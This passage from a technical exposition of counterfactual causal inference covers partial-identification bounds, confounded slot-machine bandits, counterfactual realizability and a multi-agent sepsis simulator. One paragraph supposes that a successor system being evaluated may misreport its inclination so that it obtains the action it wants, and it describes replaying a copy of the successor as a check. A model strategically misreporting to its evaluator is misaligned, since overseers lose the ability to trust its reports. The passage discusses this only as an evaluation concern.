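The two outcomes share the noise term U, so they fall in one component, which requires X to be both x and x' at the same time. The hospital query has the same conflict, because the patient died without the drug and the question is what would have happened with it. The range of 0.015 to 0.038 would therefore remain even if the hospital could run every such experiment.

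Shpitser and Pearl prove that their algorithms are *complete*, meaning that whenever an algorithm fails, two models exist that share the graph and all the experimental results but give different answers to the query. After a failure, an evaluator can stop looking for a formula and either find bounds or add an assumption that the graph does not express, such as monotonicity. Correa and Bareinboim prove that their three rewriting rules are also complete for queries answered from records and experiments.

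### Bounds for larger models

Tian and Pearl's formulas apply when the action and the outcome each have two possible values. For larger models, the evaluator needs a way to search all the structural causal models that fit the data, even though the noise terms could take infinitely many values.

The search is possible because only a patient's pattern of responses matters. However complicated the unobserved biology, there are only four patterns for a drug and survival: the drug saves the patient, the drug kills them, they live either way, or they die either way. A noise term with four values can therefore represent the unobserved biology. If survival depends on two binary causes, there are 16 patterns, and with four binary causes there are 65,536.

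Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, prove that this replacement works for any causal graph without loops whose observed variables have finitely many values. Models with finite noise terms can reproduce every counterfactual distribution the graph allows. Finding the sharp bounds then becomes an optimisation problem whose unknowns are the probabilities of the noise values. The problem usually involves products of these probabilities because the noise terms are independent, and solving it exactly can take exponentially long.

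Zhang and colleagues therefore approximate the bounds by sampling. Their algorithm repeatedly draws models in proportion to how well they explain the data and calculates the counterfactual in each. The range of the answers approaches the sharp bounds as the data grow. When they tested it on an identifiable query, the range shrank to the true value, as expected.

Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds*, prove that the problem is NP-hard even for graphs in which at most one path joins any two variables, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their approximation starts from random noise probabilities and adjusts them step by step until the model fits the data as well as any model could. Each run produces one such model, so the evaluator repeats the process from many starting points and takes the lowest and highest answers as approximate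 bounds.

The range from such runs always lies inside the true bounds, so it may be too narrow. In tests on 101 artificial models with 5 to 19 variables, fewer than 200 runs usually brought the error below a tenth of the width of the bounds. Zaffalon and colleagues estimate how likely the range is to be nearly complete. If nine runs all give the same answer, the probability that the query is identifiable is about 98.5% by their formula.

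The ranges that the two groups report vary greatly in width.

| Source | Query | Range found | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | PNS for a two-valued action and outcome, from 1,000 records | 0 to 0.678 | 0.187 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Average health after a stroke, from 0 to 3, with aspirin alone | 0.44 to 2.32 | 1.34 |
| Zhang and colleagues | A counterfactual on three ten-valued variables, from records and experiments | 0.49 to 0.85 | 0.64 |
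| Zaffalon and colleagues | PNS of home assistance for dying at home | 0.30 to 0.31 | Unknown |
| Zaffalon and colleagues | PNS of the patient's awareness of dying | 0.03 to 0.10 | Unknown |
| Zaffalon and colleagues | PNS of the family's awareness | 0.06 to 0.10 | Unknown |

The last three rows concern terminally ill cancer patients, most of whom would prefer to die at home but die in an institution. One noise term in this model has 65,536 values, and 160 runs took about 75 minutes. The range for home assistance doesn't overlap the ranges for the other two measures, so the evaluator can rank home assistance first without knowing any of the three values exactly. A range of 0 to 0.678, however, would support hardly any decision. The data for the cancer study came from a published model, not directly from patients' records.

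In a companion paper, *Approximating Counterfactual Bounds while Fusing Observational, Biased and Randomised Data Sources* (2023), Zaffalon and colleagues extend the method to combinations of trials and records, including records that systematically leave out some groups.

Several papers from 2026 make bounds easier to calculate or require less knowledge of the graph. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) shows how to tell from the graph and the query whether a single linear program, which a computer can solve quickly, will give the sharp bounds. The test covers graphs in which each confounded component has at most two unobserved causes. A typical obstacle to using a single linear program is a query about two counterfactual outcomes in separate components, because its probability is the product of two unknowns.

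Bellot's software, partialid, lets the user combine assumptions and switches to slower methods when the test fails. In an example on job training, it bounds the probability of employment if everyone received training between 0.557 and 0.857, assuming that training never prevents anyone from being employed. This query is interventional, so even second-rung queries can have wide bounds when the records may be confounded.

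Rossetto and Antonucci (2026), in *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, use only the order of events that the question implies, not the graph. For example, asking whether a patient would have survived with the drug presupposes that the treatment came before the outcome. One linear program then gives sharp bounds for any counterfactual query on variables with finitely many values. The bounds are usually wider without the graph. With the hospital's treatment and survival records but no graph or trial, the answer for the patient who died could be anything from 0 to 1. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses whatever part of the graph is known to tighten Tian and Pearl's bounds.

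Formulas have also improved for actions and outcomes with more than two values, such as several doses of a drug. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gave bounds that an evaluator can calculate directly, and Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, proved that they are sharp for any number of values. Shu, Lei and Li (2026), in *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge*, tighten such bounds with covariates, like the symptom in the hospital example, and with variables that lie between the action and the outcome. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) uses a neural network, trained on artificial examples, to predict the bounds instead of calculating them separately for each dataset.

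All these bounds treat the observed frequencies as exact probabilities, but frequencies from a finite sample are only estimates. Zaffalon and colleagues give an example with 700 patients in which the standard bounds put the PNS at no more than 0.015, although it is 0.15 in the model they assume is true. They conclude that bounds are not guaranteed unless the evaluator knows the equations.

The warning is fair for small samples, but the example exaggerates the danger. Under the supposed model, 47% of treated women recover, but only 1 of 110 did in the sample. The chance of so few recoveries is less than 1 in 10^28, although Zaffalon and colleagues describe the sample as "not at all unlikely". If the graph is right, sharp bounds calculated from the true probabilities always contain the true answer, and with enough data the observed frequencies come close to those probabilities. With a few hundred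 records, an evaluator should widen the bounds to allow for sampling error.

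## Slot machines with a hidden cause: what the successor's inclination reveals

A randomised trial overrides the successor's choice without recording what it would have done by itself. This inclination can be evidence about other unrecorded conditions. An experimenter who notes the inclination before overriding it can answer some counterfactual queries that ordinary trials cannot. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) shows how this works in an invented casino.

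### A casino that profits from habit

The casino has two slot machines, M1 and M2. Half the players are drunk, and the machines' lights blink half the time, independently of who is playing. The players, who take the successor's role, don't realise that these two conditions determine which machine they go to. The machines detect both conditions and adjust the chance of winning.

| Player | Lights | Player's own choice | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
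|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Off | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In every row, the player's own choice is the worse machine. Someone watching the casino floor would see players win 15% of the time on either machine, the average of 0.10 and 0.20.

The law requires a win rate of at least 30%. State inspectors recruit players at random and send each to a random machine. In this trial, each machine's win rate is the average of all four entries in its column, which is 30%, so the casino passes the inspection even though its ordinary customers win at half the legal minimum rate.

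Neither set of figures gives a reason to prefer one machine. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl also tried standard bandit algorithms, which learn by trial and error which of several options pays best. These did no better than choosing by coin flip, because they learn the same averages the inspectors found.

The gap between 0.15 and 0.30 is a clue that something influences both the choice and the payout. The paper's rule, the *regret decision criterion*, uses this clue. For a player inclined towards machine a, it picks the machine a' with the highest value of:

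P(Y_a' = 1 | A = a)

Players inclined towards M1 are either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights blinking. They win 15% of the time on M1 but would win 45% of the time on M2, the average of 50% and 40% in those two cases. The figures are reversed for players inclined towards M2. Everyone should therefore play the machine they are not inclined towards, which triples their chance of winning and is the best choice even for someone who knows both hidden conditions.

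In a second version of the casino, the three approaches give three different recommendations.

| | Players who choose it | Randomised trial | Players inclined towards M1 | Players inclined towards M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First casino, M1 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| First casino, M2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Second casino, M1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Second casino, M2 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

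In the second casino, M1 looks better in the observational data and M2 looks better in the trial, but the rule again assigns every player to the machine they were not inclined towards. Always playing M1 wins 35% of the time and always playing M2 wins 37.5%, while following the rule wins 45%.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl ran 1,000 simulations of each casino, each lasting 1,000 rounds. They compared three versions of Thompson sampling, an algorithm that randomly draws a plausible payout for each machine, based on the data so far, and plays the machine with the highest draw. The figures below are average regrets, meaning how much less each version won than a player who knows the hidden conditions would have.

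| Learner | First casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the inclination | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Treats the inclination as one more observed variable | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Follows the paper's rule and starts from casino-floor records | 0.9 | 4.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from recording the inclination. The third learner has a head start because the records already show how each machine pays the players who are inclined towards it. It only has to learn what happens when players go against their inclination.

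### The formula for two actions

The quantity in the paper's rule is a what-if query, the chance of a good outcome under the alternative action among cases where the successor would by itself have chosen a. Subtracting P(y | a), the actual success rate in these cases, gives what statisticians call the *effect of the treatment on the treated*.

With only two actions, an evaluator can calculate it from a trial and ordinary records, by the same subtraction that found the 350 untreated patients whom the drug would have left alive. *Probabilistic Counterfactuals*, a set of lecture notes, derives the formula by splitting the cases according to what the successor would have chosen:

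P(y_a') = P(y_a' | a) · P(a) + P(y_a' | a') · P(a')

The last term is just P(y, a'), the share of all cases in which the successor took a' and the outcome was good, so rearranging gives:

P(y_a' | a) = [P(y_a') − P(y, a')] / P(a)

For players inclined towards M1 in the first casino, this is (0.30 − 0.15 · 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.45, as before. For the hospital's untreated patients, it is (0.25 − 0.215) / 0.71, or about 0.049. Adjusting for the symptom gave the same figure, but this calculation uses a trial instead, so it would work even if nobody had recorded the symptom.

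As with three or more doses of a drug, the formula breaks down with a third action. Suppose the casino adds a machine M3, and each machine attracts a third of the players. M3 pays out 15% of the time to those who choose it and 30% of the time in a trial. Splitting the players by inclination now gives:

0.30 = (1/3) · P(y_M3 | M1) + (1/3) · P(y_M3 | M2) + (1/3) · 0.15

The two unknown rates must add up to 0.75, but the evaluator can't determine either one. M3 might pay 0.75 to players inclined towards M1 and nothing to those inclined towards M2, or the reverse, or 0.375 to both groups.

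### Recording the inclination, then randomising the action

The evaluator can separate the two rates by recording, before each player acts, which machine the player is inclined to use, and then assigning a machine at random. Among players inclined to use M1 but assigned M3, the share who win estimates P(y_M3 | M1). This works for any number of actions, given enough players for each combination of inclination and assignment.

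The same experiment also supplies the other two kinds of data. The rounds in which the draw matches the inclination show what happens when players follow their own choice. All the rounds together, with the inclinations ignored, give the results of an ordinary trial.

*Probabilistic Counterfactuals* describes a medical version, in which researchers run a normal randomised trial and also ask a panel of physicians what each would have prescribed for every patient. The panel doesn't treat anyone, so one trial can assess several decision-makers on the same patients. An evaluator choosing between candidate successors could use the same design. According to the notes, its applications have been tested only in theory.

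It may seem odd that an experiment can answer a counterfactual query. The explanation is that a decision has two stages, an inclination I and an action A, which a graph can show separately. With U for the hidden conditions, the graph is:

U → I → A → Y, U → Y

Randomising the action removes the arrow from I to A but leaves I as evidence about U. The query becomes P(Y = 1 | do(A = a'), I = a). This is an ordinary interventional query, because the action cannot affect an inclination that came before it. It looks counterfactual only in a graph that uses one node for both the inclination and the action. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (Skalnes, 2022) proves a general version of this equivalence.

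As with the hospital patients whose symptom was known, the successor's inclination adds no information once the evaluator knows everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome.

### Which counterfactuals an experiment can reach

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, work out the limits of this kind of experiment. They call a distribution *realizable* if some sequence of physical actions can draw samples from it. Their central assumption is that each case, such as a patient or a round on a slot machine, can go through each causal mechanism only once. A doctor could give a patient one drug, then an antidote, then the other drug, but the first drug may have changed the patient, who then counts as a new case.

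Experimenters can sometimes change an action for one of its effects while leaving it unchanged for another. In one of the paper's examples, a college sends each applicant's CV to two models, one for admission and one for a scholarship. Only the name on the CV indicates the applicant's race, so the college can put different names on the two copies. It can then measure how often an applicant would pass the admission stage under one name and be refused a scholarship under the other.

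Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that if the experimenter can make such changes separately for every arrow in the graph, a distribution is realizable exactly when it does not require the same variable under two different settings. The test covers the variables in the query and any of their causes that still matter under the supposed actions. For a successor with action A and outcome Y, it gives these results.

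| Question | Distribution needed | Can an experiment sample it? |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the alternative action succeed? | P(Y_a') | Yes, with an ordinary trial |
| How often would it succeed when the successor is inclined towards a? | P(Y_a', A) | Yes, if the experimenter records the inclination |
| The successor took a and failed. Would a' have succeeded? | P(Y_a', A, Y) | No |
| Would a' succeed and a fail on the same occasion? | P(Y_a', Y_a) | No |

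The third question is outside the boundary because Y appears twice. The evaluator has to run the outcome's mechanism with the actual action to learn that the successor failed, and would have to run it again with the same noise to learn what the alternative would have produced. Recording the inclination doesn't help, because the evaluator would learn only what the successor was going to do. Likewise, recording Mary's intended bets would not show which of the two dealers she faced in the game of chance.

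A query can sometimes include evidence about a different consequence of the action. Suppose the successor's order to a delivery firm affects both the arrival time and the fuel bill. If both depend on the road the van takes, asking when the van would have arrived under another order, given the actual fuel bill, would require it to take two roads at once. If the order instead reaches the driver and the fuel supplier separately, the experimenter can change it for the driver alone, so the query is allowed.

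Such evidence can improve decisions. Raghavan and Bareinboim describe someone who uses a social media platform every evening, on a desktop or a phone, and wants to stay within a time limit. The platform exploits her habits, as the casino does. She stays within the limit 65% of the time by following her inclination, 70% by using a randomly chosen device and 75% by taking her inclination into account. She reaches 80% by also logging in on a random device to see which advertisements appear before deciding which device to use. From the advertisements she can learn something about the hidden conditions that she can't learn from her inclination.

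The once-only assumption suits patients better than software. The college could run the same CV through its scholarship model twice, with a different name each time. If the model has no randomness, the two results would show directly whether the name changed the decision for that applicant, which is the fourth question in the table. If a successor's environment is a simulator that can repeat its random numbers, an evaluator may be able to do the same with it.

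Yang and Bareinboim use the boundary to decide how strong a causal graph's assumptions should be. They define two types of graph between the causal Bayes net and the full structural model. In the first, all the effects of an action receive the same randomised value, while in the second, each effect can receive its own, as in the college's experiment. The missing arrows in these graphs represent only assumptions that an experiment could in principle refute.

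A graph of the full structural equations encodes more assumptions. It may imply, for example, that a patient's pair of outcomes, with and without a drug, is independent of whether they would have taken it. No experiment of this kind can check that, because no experiment observes both outcomes for the same patient. Yang and Bareinboim recommend the weakest type of graph that can still express the query. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* instead lets analysts choose the untestable part of a model openly and keep it separate from the part that data can test. As *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) points out, a structural model gives a counterfactual a definite value even if no available experiment can measure it.

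Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) prove in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* that, if the causal graph is the only assumption and every probability is above zero, no query outside the boundary is identifiable from any combination of realizable experiments. The bounds may still meet for particular figures, as they did in the lawsuit over Mr A, and a further assumption such as monotonicity can also yield a single answer.

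Recording the successor's inclination would not narrow the bounds for the hospital's patient who died. With two actions, the subtraction formula already gives everything the new experiment would measure, so the range without the symptom stays at 0 to 7.2%. With three or more actions, the experiment can narrow the range. Raghavan and Bareinboim report a larger improvement, but they compare their bounds with a benchmark that doesn't make full use of the records. For the hospital, that benchmark would give an upper limit of 52%.

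Grouping cases by inclination can make bounds more useful even when they remain wide. In a simulated addiction programme from the same paper, the average benefit of offering everyone counselling is between −1.3 and 1.6, so the organisers cannot tell whether to offer it. The benefit is between 5.7 and 11.6 for participants who would not normally have received counselling, and between −2.5 and −0.1 for those who would have. The programme should therefore reverse its usual assignments, much as the gamblers should switch machines.

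### When the recorded inclination is the wrong one

These methods assume that the recorded inclination is what the successor would have done. Suppose the record is wrong in 20% of rounds in the first casino, whichever machine the player favours. Players recorded as favouring M1 would then win 39% of the time on M2 (0.8 · 0.45 + 0.2 · 0.15) and 21% on M1. The advice to switch is still right, but the benefit looks smaller than it is. If the record is wrong half the time, both figures are 30%, so the record is useless for choosing a machine.

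An evaluator can detect some of these errors. When the random draw matches the recorded inclination, players should win as often as they do on the casino floor, so a rate of 21% instead of 15% would mean something is wrong. With two actions, the evaluator can also compare the experiment's 39% with the 45% from the subtraction formula.

Skalnes imagines a driver whose steering wheel contains a computer that senses which way he is about to turn and can change the direction. The computer must sense his choice accurately, the road conditions must stay the same while it intervenes, and the override itself must have no separate effect on the outcome. If the driver panics when the wheel moves against him, the evaluator can learn little from a crash about what would have happened had he chosen that direction himself.

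A successor that reports its inclination may have a reason to misreport it. If it knows that the evaluator always reverses its choice, it can get the action it wants by reporting the other one. An evaluator with the successor's code could avoid relying on the report by running a copy of the successor up to the point of decision. The copy would need the same inputs and, if the successor chooses partly at random, the same random numbers.

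Successive actions create a further difficulty. In Skalnes's second example, the driver sets the turn signal and then steers. If the computer changes the signal, the driver may steer differently, so the computer no longer observes how he would have steered after his own signal. Skalnes leaves open whether an experiment can recover the original counterfactual, where both actions differ from what the driver would have done. By Raghavan and Bareinboim's criterion, an experiment can recover it if the computer changes only the lights that other drivers see, while the dashboard still shows the driver his own signal. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the use of recorded inclinations to longer sequences of decisions and reports that this approach consistently outperforms standard algorithms that lack counterfactual reasoning.

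## A sepsis simulator: many steps and other agents who respond

In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) study a simulated intensive care patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI assistant recommends one of eight possible combinations of antibiotics, mechanical ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A clinician, who takes the successor's role, accepts the recommendation or chooses another combination. The treatment succeeds if the patient survives for 20 rounds or leaves the hospital earlier.

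In one simulated case, the AI recommended antibiotics with ventilation at step 10, the clinician accepted, and the treatment failed. Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate that if the clinician had overridden the AI and given antibiotics with vasopressors, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. This estimate answers a hindsight query because the evidence includes the whole course of the treatment and its failure.

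### From a decision process to structural equations

The usual model for such a problem is a *Markov decision process*. It has states, actions and a table of transition probabilities, and the next state depends only on the current state and actions. Each agent chooses its actions according to its own policy. Together, the transition table and the policies form a causal Bayes net with a new copy of every variable for each round.

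To turn this net into a structural causal model, the evaluator gives every state and every action its own equation and noise term. With S_t for the state at step t, A_t for the actions of all the agents and A_{i,t} for the action of agent i, the equations are:

S_t = f(S_{t−1}, A_{t−1}, U_t)

A_{i,t} = g_i(S_t, V_{i,t})

The noise terms U and V are independent of each other. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) prove in *Agent-Specific Effects* that equations of this form can reproduce any decision process with any policies.

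The evaluator can then apply abduction, action and prediction to the whole course of treatment. Abduction is easier here than for the half-adder with hidden inputs, because the evaluator has seen every state and action. The evaluator can therefore update each noise term from its own transition, and the terms stay independent. The evaluator then sets the treatment at step 10 to antibiotics with vasopressors (action) and runs the equations forward with the updated noise (prediction). Everything before the override stays the same, but afterwards the patient's state and both agents' actions may differ.

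Triantafyllou and colleagues repeat this for 100 draws of the noise and average the results. They then subtract the actual outcome, a failure scored as 0, to get the *total counterfactual effect* of the override, 0.82. The standard error of about 0.04 reflects only the random sampling, not any error in the equations.

### How much of the effect passes through other decisions

The override could have helped in two ways. Vasopressors might have been better for the patient, and the patient's changed condition might have led both agents to choose better treatments later. To separate these effects, Triantafyllou and colleagues add a scenario in which the patient receives the actual treatment at step 10, but both agents then take the actions they would have taken after the override.

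| Scenario | Treatment at step 10 | Later actions | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Ventilation | As they were | 0 |
| Mixed | Ventilation | As after the override | 0.374 |
| Override | Vasopressors | As after the override | 0.82 |

The gain from the actual to the mixed scenario, 0.374 (45.6% of the total), passes through later decisions. The remaining 0.446, from the mixed scenario to the override, passes through the patient's state. No hospital could carry out the mixed scenario, because the agents in it respond to a different condition from the one their patient is in.

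The two parts have different starting points. If the patient's part were also measured from the actual scenario, by changing the treatment at step 10 and holding all later actions as they were, the parts would not always add up to the total. Suppose the patient is saved only if the override happens and the agents also change their later treatments. Both parts would then be 0, although the total effect is 1. If either change were enough on its own, both parts would be 1 and their sum would be 2.

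Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore measure the patient's part backwards from the override. They ask what would be lost if the patient had received the actual treatment at step 10 while the later actions stayed as they would have been after the override. This *reverse state-specific effect* is −0.446, and subtracting it gives the total:

0.82 = 0.374 − (−0.446)

The sum is always exact because the mixed scenario is added once and subtracted once. The opposite mixture, with vasopressors at step 10 and the actual actions afterwards, would also give an exact sum but might split the effect differently, so the 45.6% depends partly on the choice of mixture. The published method attributes the whole effect to the patient's state if the patient needs both changes, and to the later decisions if either change is enough.

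The part of the effect that passes through decisions can be divided further. *Agent-Specific Effects* introduced the *agent-specific effect*, which is the effect when only one agent acts as it would have after the change and the others repeat their actual actions. These individual effects need not add up to the joint effect either, and in the sepsis experiments their sum differed from it by as much as 95%. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could be added. In the sepsis case, it attributes more of the 0.374 to the AI's later recommendations than to the clinician's later choices.

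The split can be used to assign blame. We might expect the clinician to foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI will respond. On this view, according to Triantafyllou and colleagues, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for the choice at step 10. The other 26.5% of the effect passes through the AI's responses.

The split also matters when the AI is the agent being evaluated. An alternative recommendation might have saved the patient only because the clinician would have overridden it. *Agent-Specific Effects* reports that this kind of dependence on the clinician's response is common in the simulator. Even when the clinician had fairly high trust in the AI, close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions with a total effect above 0.8 also had an effect above 0.75 through the clinician alone.

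An experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues, in which a language model directed two robots, shows that two changes can have the same total effect but differ in how much of it passes through the agents. The researchers first forced one robot to pick up a different object from the one the language model had requested. They then left the robot alone and changed the request. Both changes had the same total effect on the reward, but the effect of changing the request passed entirely through the agents because the language model could not move anything itself.

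### One transition and several answers

All these figures depend on the equations, which the transition probabilities leave open. A single round of treatment is enough to show how much this matters. Suppose the patient's condition can get worse, stay the same or get better, with these probabilities:

| | Worse | Same | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual action | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Alternative action | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

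The successor took the actual action and the patient stayed the same. How likely is it that the patient would have got better under the alternative?

**One shared draw.** Triantafyllou and colleagues assume *noise monotonicity*. The evaluator puts the possible values of a variable in a fixed order, and a higher value of the noise term must never move the variable down that order, whatever its direct causes are. The simplest such model draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and picks the first outcome whose cumulative probability reaches U. Ordered from worse to better, the outcomes take up these ranges:

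| | Worse | Same | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual action | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Alternative action | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |

Since the patient stayed the same, U was between 0.3 and 0.8. The patient would have got better if U was above 0.5, so the probability of improvement is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.60.

**The Gumbel-max model.** Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give each possible outcome j its own noise term G_j. The outcome with the highest score occurs:

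S' = argmax_j [log P(j | s, a) + G_j]

The noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each outcome is selected with exactly its own probability. Software can choose a language model's next word in the same way. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses such equations for agents' actions and observations as well as for states.

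For a counterfactual, the evaluator keeps the noise that made "same" win and recalculates the scores with the alternative action's probabilities. Let p be the probabilities under the actual action and p' those under the alternative. The chance that outcome i wins under both is:

1 / Σ_j max(p_j / p_i, p'_j / p'_i)

For "same", this is 1 / (2/3 + 1 + 5/3) = 0.3. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of the observation gives a 0.60 chance that the patient would have stayed the same anyway. A similar calculation gives about 0.01 for "worse", which leaves 0.39 for "better".

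The probabilities alone are consistent with any answer from 0 to 1. "Same" under the actual action and "better" under the alternative each have a probability of 0.5, and a mechanism could make them always occur together or never.

The order of the outcomes also matters for the shared draw:

| Assumption | Worse | Same | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw, ordered worse, same, better | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
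| One draw, ordered same, better, worse | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| One draw, ordered same, worse, better | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| None | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.60 | 0 to 1 |

Noise monotonicity makes the counterfactual answers identifiable once the evaluator has chosen an order for every variable. The order is obvious for three outcomes that run from worse to better, but a state that combines several vital signs has no natural order, because blood pressure may be better in one state and oxygen levels better in another.

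### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag give an example in which using the same random draw for two actions produces a strange result. Four outcomes have probabilities (0.25, 0.25, 0.30, 0.20) under the action taken and (0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.50) under the alternative, and outcome 2 is observed. If the outcomes are in numerical order, the alternative would certainly have led to outcome 3, even though it makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. If the last two outcomes are swapped, the alternative would certainly have led to outcome 4.

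They propose *counterfactual stability* to exclude the switch to outcome 3. If outcome i occurred, the alternative may change it to j only if it multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i:

p'_j / p_j > p'_i / p_i

The Gumbel-max model always satisfies this condition. When an outcome has only two values, stability and noise monotonicity (with the values in numerical order) both imply the ordinary monotonicity that gave a single answer for the van. When an outcome has more than two values, stability and noise monotonicity can conflict.

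In the patient's transition, the factors are 0.67 for "worse", 0.6 for "same" and 2.5 for "better". Because "same" has the smallest factor, stability doesn't allow "worse" or "better" to turn into "same". Every patient who would have stayed the same under the alternative must therefore also have stayed the same under the actual action. So a patient who stayed the same had a chance of exactly 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.60 of staying the same under the alternative, and at most 0.40 of getting better. The shared draw that gave 0.60 for "better" violates stability, since a draw between 0.2 and 0.3 turns "worse" into "same".

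Stability may not be the more sensible assumption here. If the alternative is a better treatment, a doctor would expect it to keep some patients stable who would otherwise have got worse. Stability excludes this possibility because it ignores the natural order of the outcomes.

### Why transition data cannot test these assumptions

The evaluator can learn the probabilities under each action from records and trials, and every model in the comparison reproduces them exactly. Any transition table has a Gumbel-max version and a shared-draw version for each possible order, so no records or trials could contradict either assumption.

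Checking averages doesn't help. Across all patients who received the actual treatment, the counterfactual chance of getting better under the alternative has to average 0.5, the interventional probability. The models divide this average differently among the patients:

| What happened | Share of patients | "Better" with one draw, worse to better | "Better" with Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
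| Same | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Worse | 0.3 | 0 | 0.35 |

Oberst and Sontag use this property to break down the expected advantage of a new treatment policy into individual cases, so that doctors can review those in which it would supposedly have made the greatest difference. The total is correct under any compatible model, but the choice of cases depends on the assumed equations.

Triantafyllou and colleagues repeated their sepsis experiments with five other randomly chosen sets of orderings and reached similar conclusions. Their comparison mainly concerned average splits over many actions, so it offers little support for the 82% in a particular case. They also assumed noise monotonicity throughout. In a test for *Agent-Specific Effects*, where they knew the true equations, using the wrong order could greatly increase the error for individual effects, but the error stayed fairly low when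 they reversed the correct order. In theory a reversal changes nothing, because 1 − U is uniform if U is, so the remaining error presumably came from sampling.

Triantafyllou and colleagues used only the simulator's probabilities. Replaying the case with the same random numbers would show how the programmers wrote the simulator, which need not match how chance works in a real patient.

### Bounds over all compatible models

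An evaluator can bound the answer over all possible sets of equations, as for a single decision, instead of choosing one set. This is difficult because there are so many possible response patterns. With n states and m actions, a noise term needs n^(nm) values to represent them all, or 10^20 for ten states and two actions. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) prove that the search through these patterns reduces to short formulas for each transition. In their tests, calculating the bounds with these formulas was 4 to 251 times faster than calculating counterfactuals with the Gumbel-max model.

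Without further assumptions, the bounds are often too wide to use. Lally and colleagues therefore impose stability and a condition they call *counterfactual monotonicity*, which differs from noise monotonicity. Under this condition, observing an outcome must not make it less likely under the alternative, nor make an outcome that could have occurred but didn't more likely.

For the patient who stayed the same, the second part limits "better" to 0.5 and "worse" to 0.2, their ordinary probabilities under the alternative. The transition probabilities limit "same" to 0.60, so the probability of "better" is at least 1 − 0.60 − 0.2 = 0.2 and at most 0.5. Lally and colleagues apply stability only to the outcome that occurred, which excludes nothing in this example. Applying it to all three outcomes would lower the upper limit to 0.40.

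The Gumbel-max answer of 0.39 is inside the range, but the 0.60 from the shared draw is not. An evaluator might reasonably object to excluding 0.60. The patient had a 30% chance of getting worse but stayed the same, which is mild evidence of a better prognosis and could make "better" more likely under the alternative. The evaluator can drop either of the method's assumptions, but without counterfactual monotonicity the upper limit for this transition would no longer be 0.5.

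The assumptions matter more in some environments than in others. In the sepsis simulator, the bounds had an average width of 0.138 with both assumptions and 0.140 with neither. In a navigation task with very unreliable movement, the corresponding widths were 0.552 and 0.646. Uncertainty about individual steps accumulates over a course of treatment. If a patient needed two improvements in a row, each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, the chance of both would be between 0.04 and 0.25, whereas the shared draw would give 0.36.

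An evaluator can use such bounds to look for alternative actions that do well even under the least favourable model. Lally and colleagues compared policies chosen this way with policies based on the Gumbel-max model. In the sepsis simulator, the worst-case reward averaged 1,660 for the bounds-based policies and −85 for the Gumbel-max policies. But in a case that had ended in catastrophe, neither approach found actions that would reliably have improved the outcome.

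These bounds assume that the transition probabilities are known. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, also allow for errors in probabilities estimated from limited data. For example, one set of estimates might imply that a different dose at one step would have prevented a bad outcome, while another set that fits the records equally well implies that no dose would have. Their method gives each transition probability a range and bounds the counterfactual answers over all the probabilities and equations that remain possible. It also searches for the fewest changes of action that would have achieved the desired result in every case. The bounds are exact except for one type of lower bound, which may be looser than necessary.

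### When the other agents can change their policies

In the sepsis calculation, the override affects what the AI and the clinician do later only by changing the patient's condition. Their policies stay the same. If the hospital had instead announced in advance that clinicians would override every recommendation for ventilation, the AI's developers might have trained it differently, and its recommendations might have been different starting in the first round.

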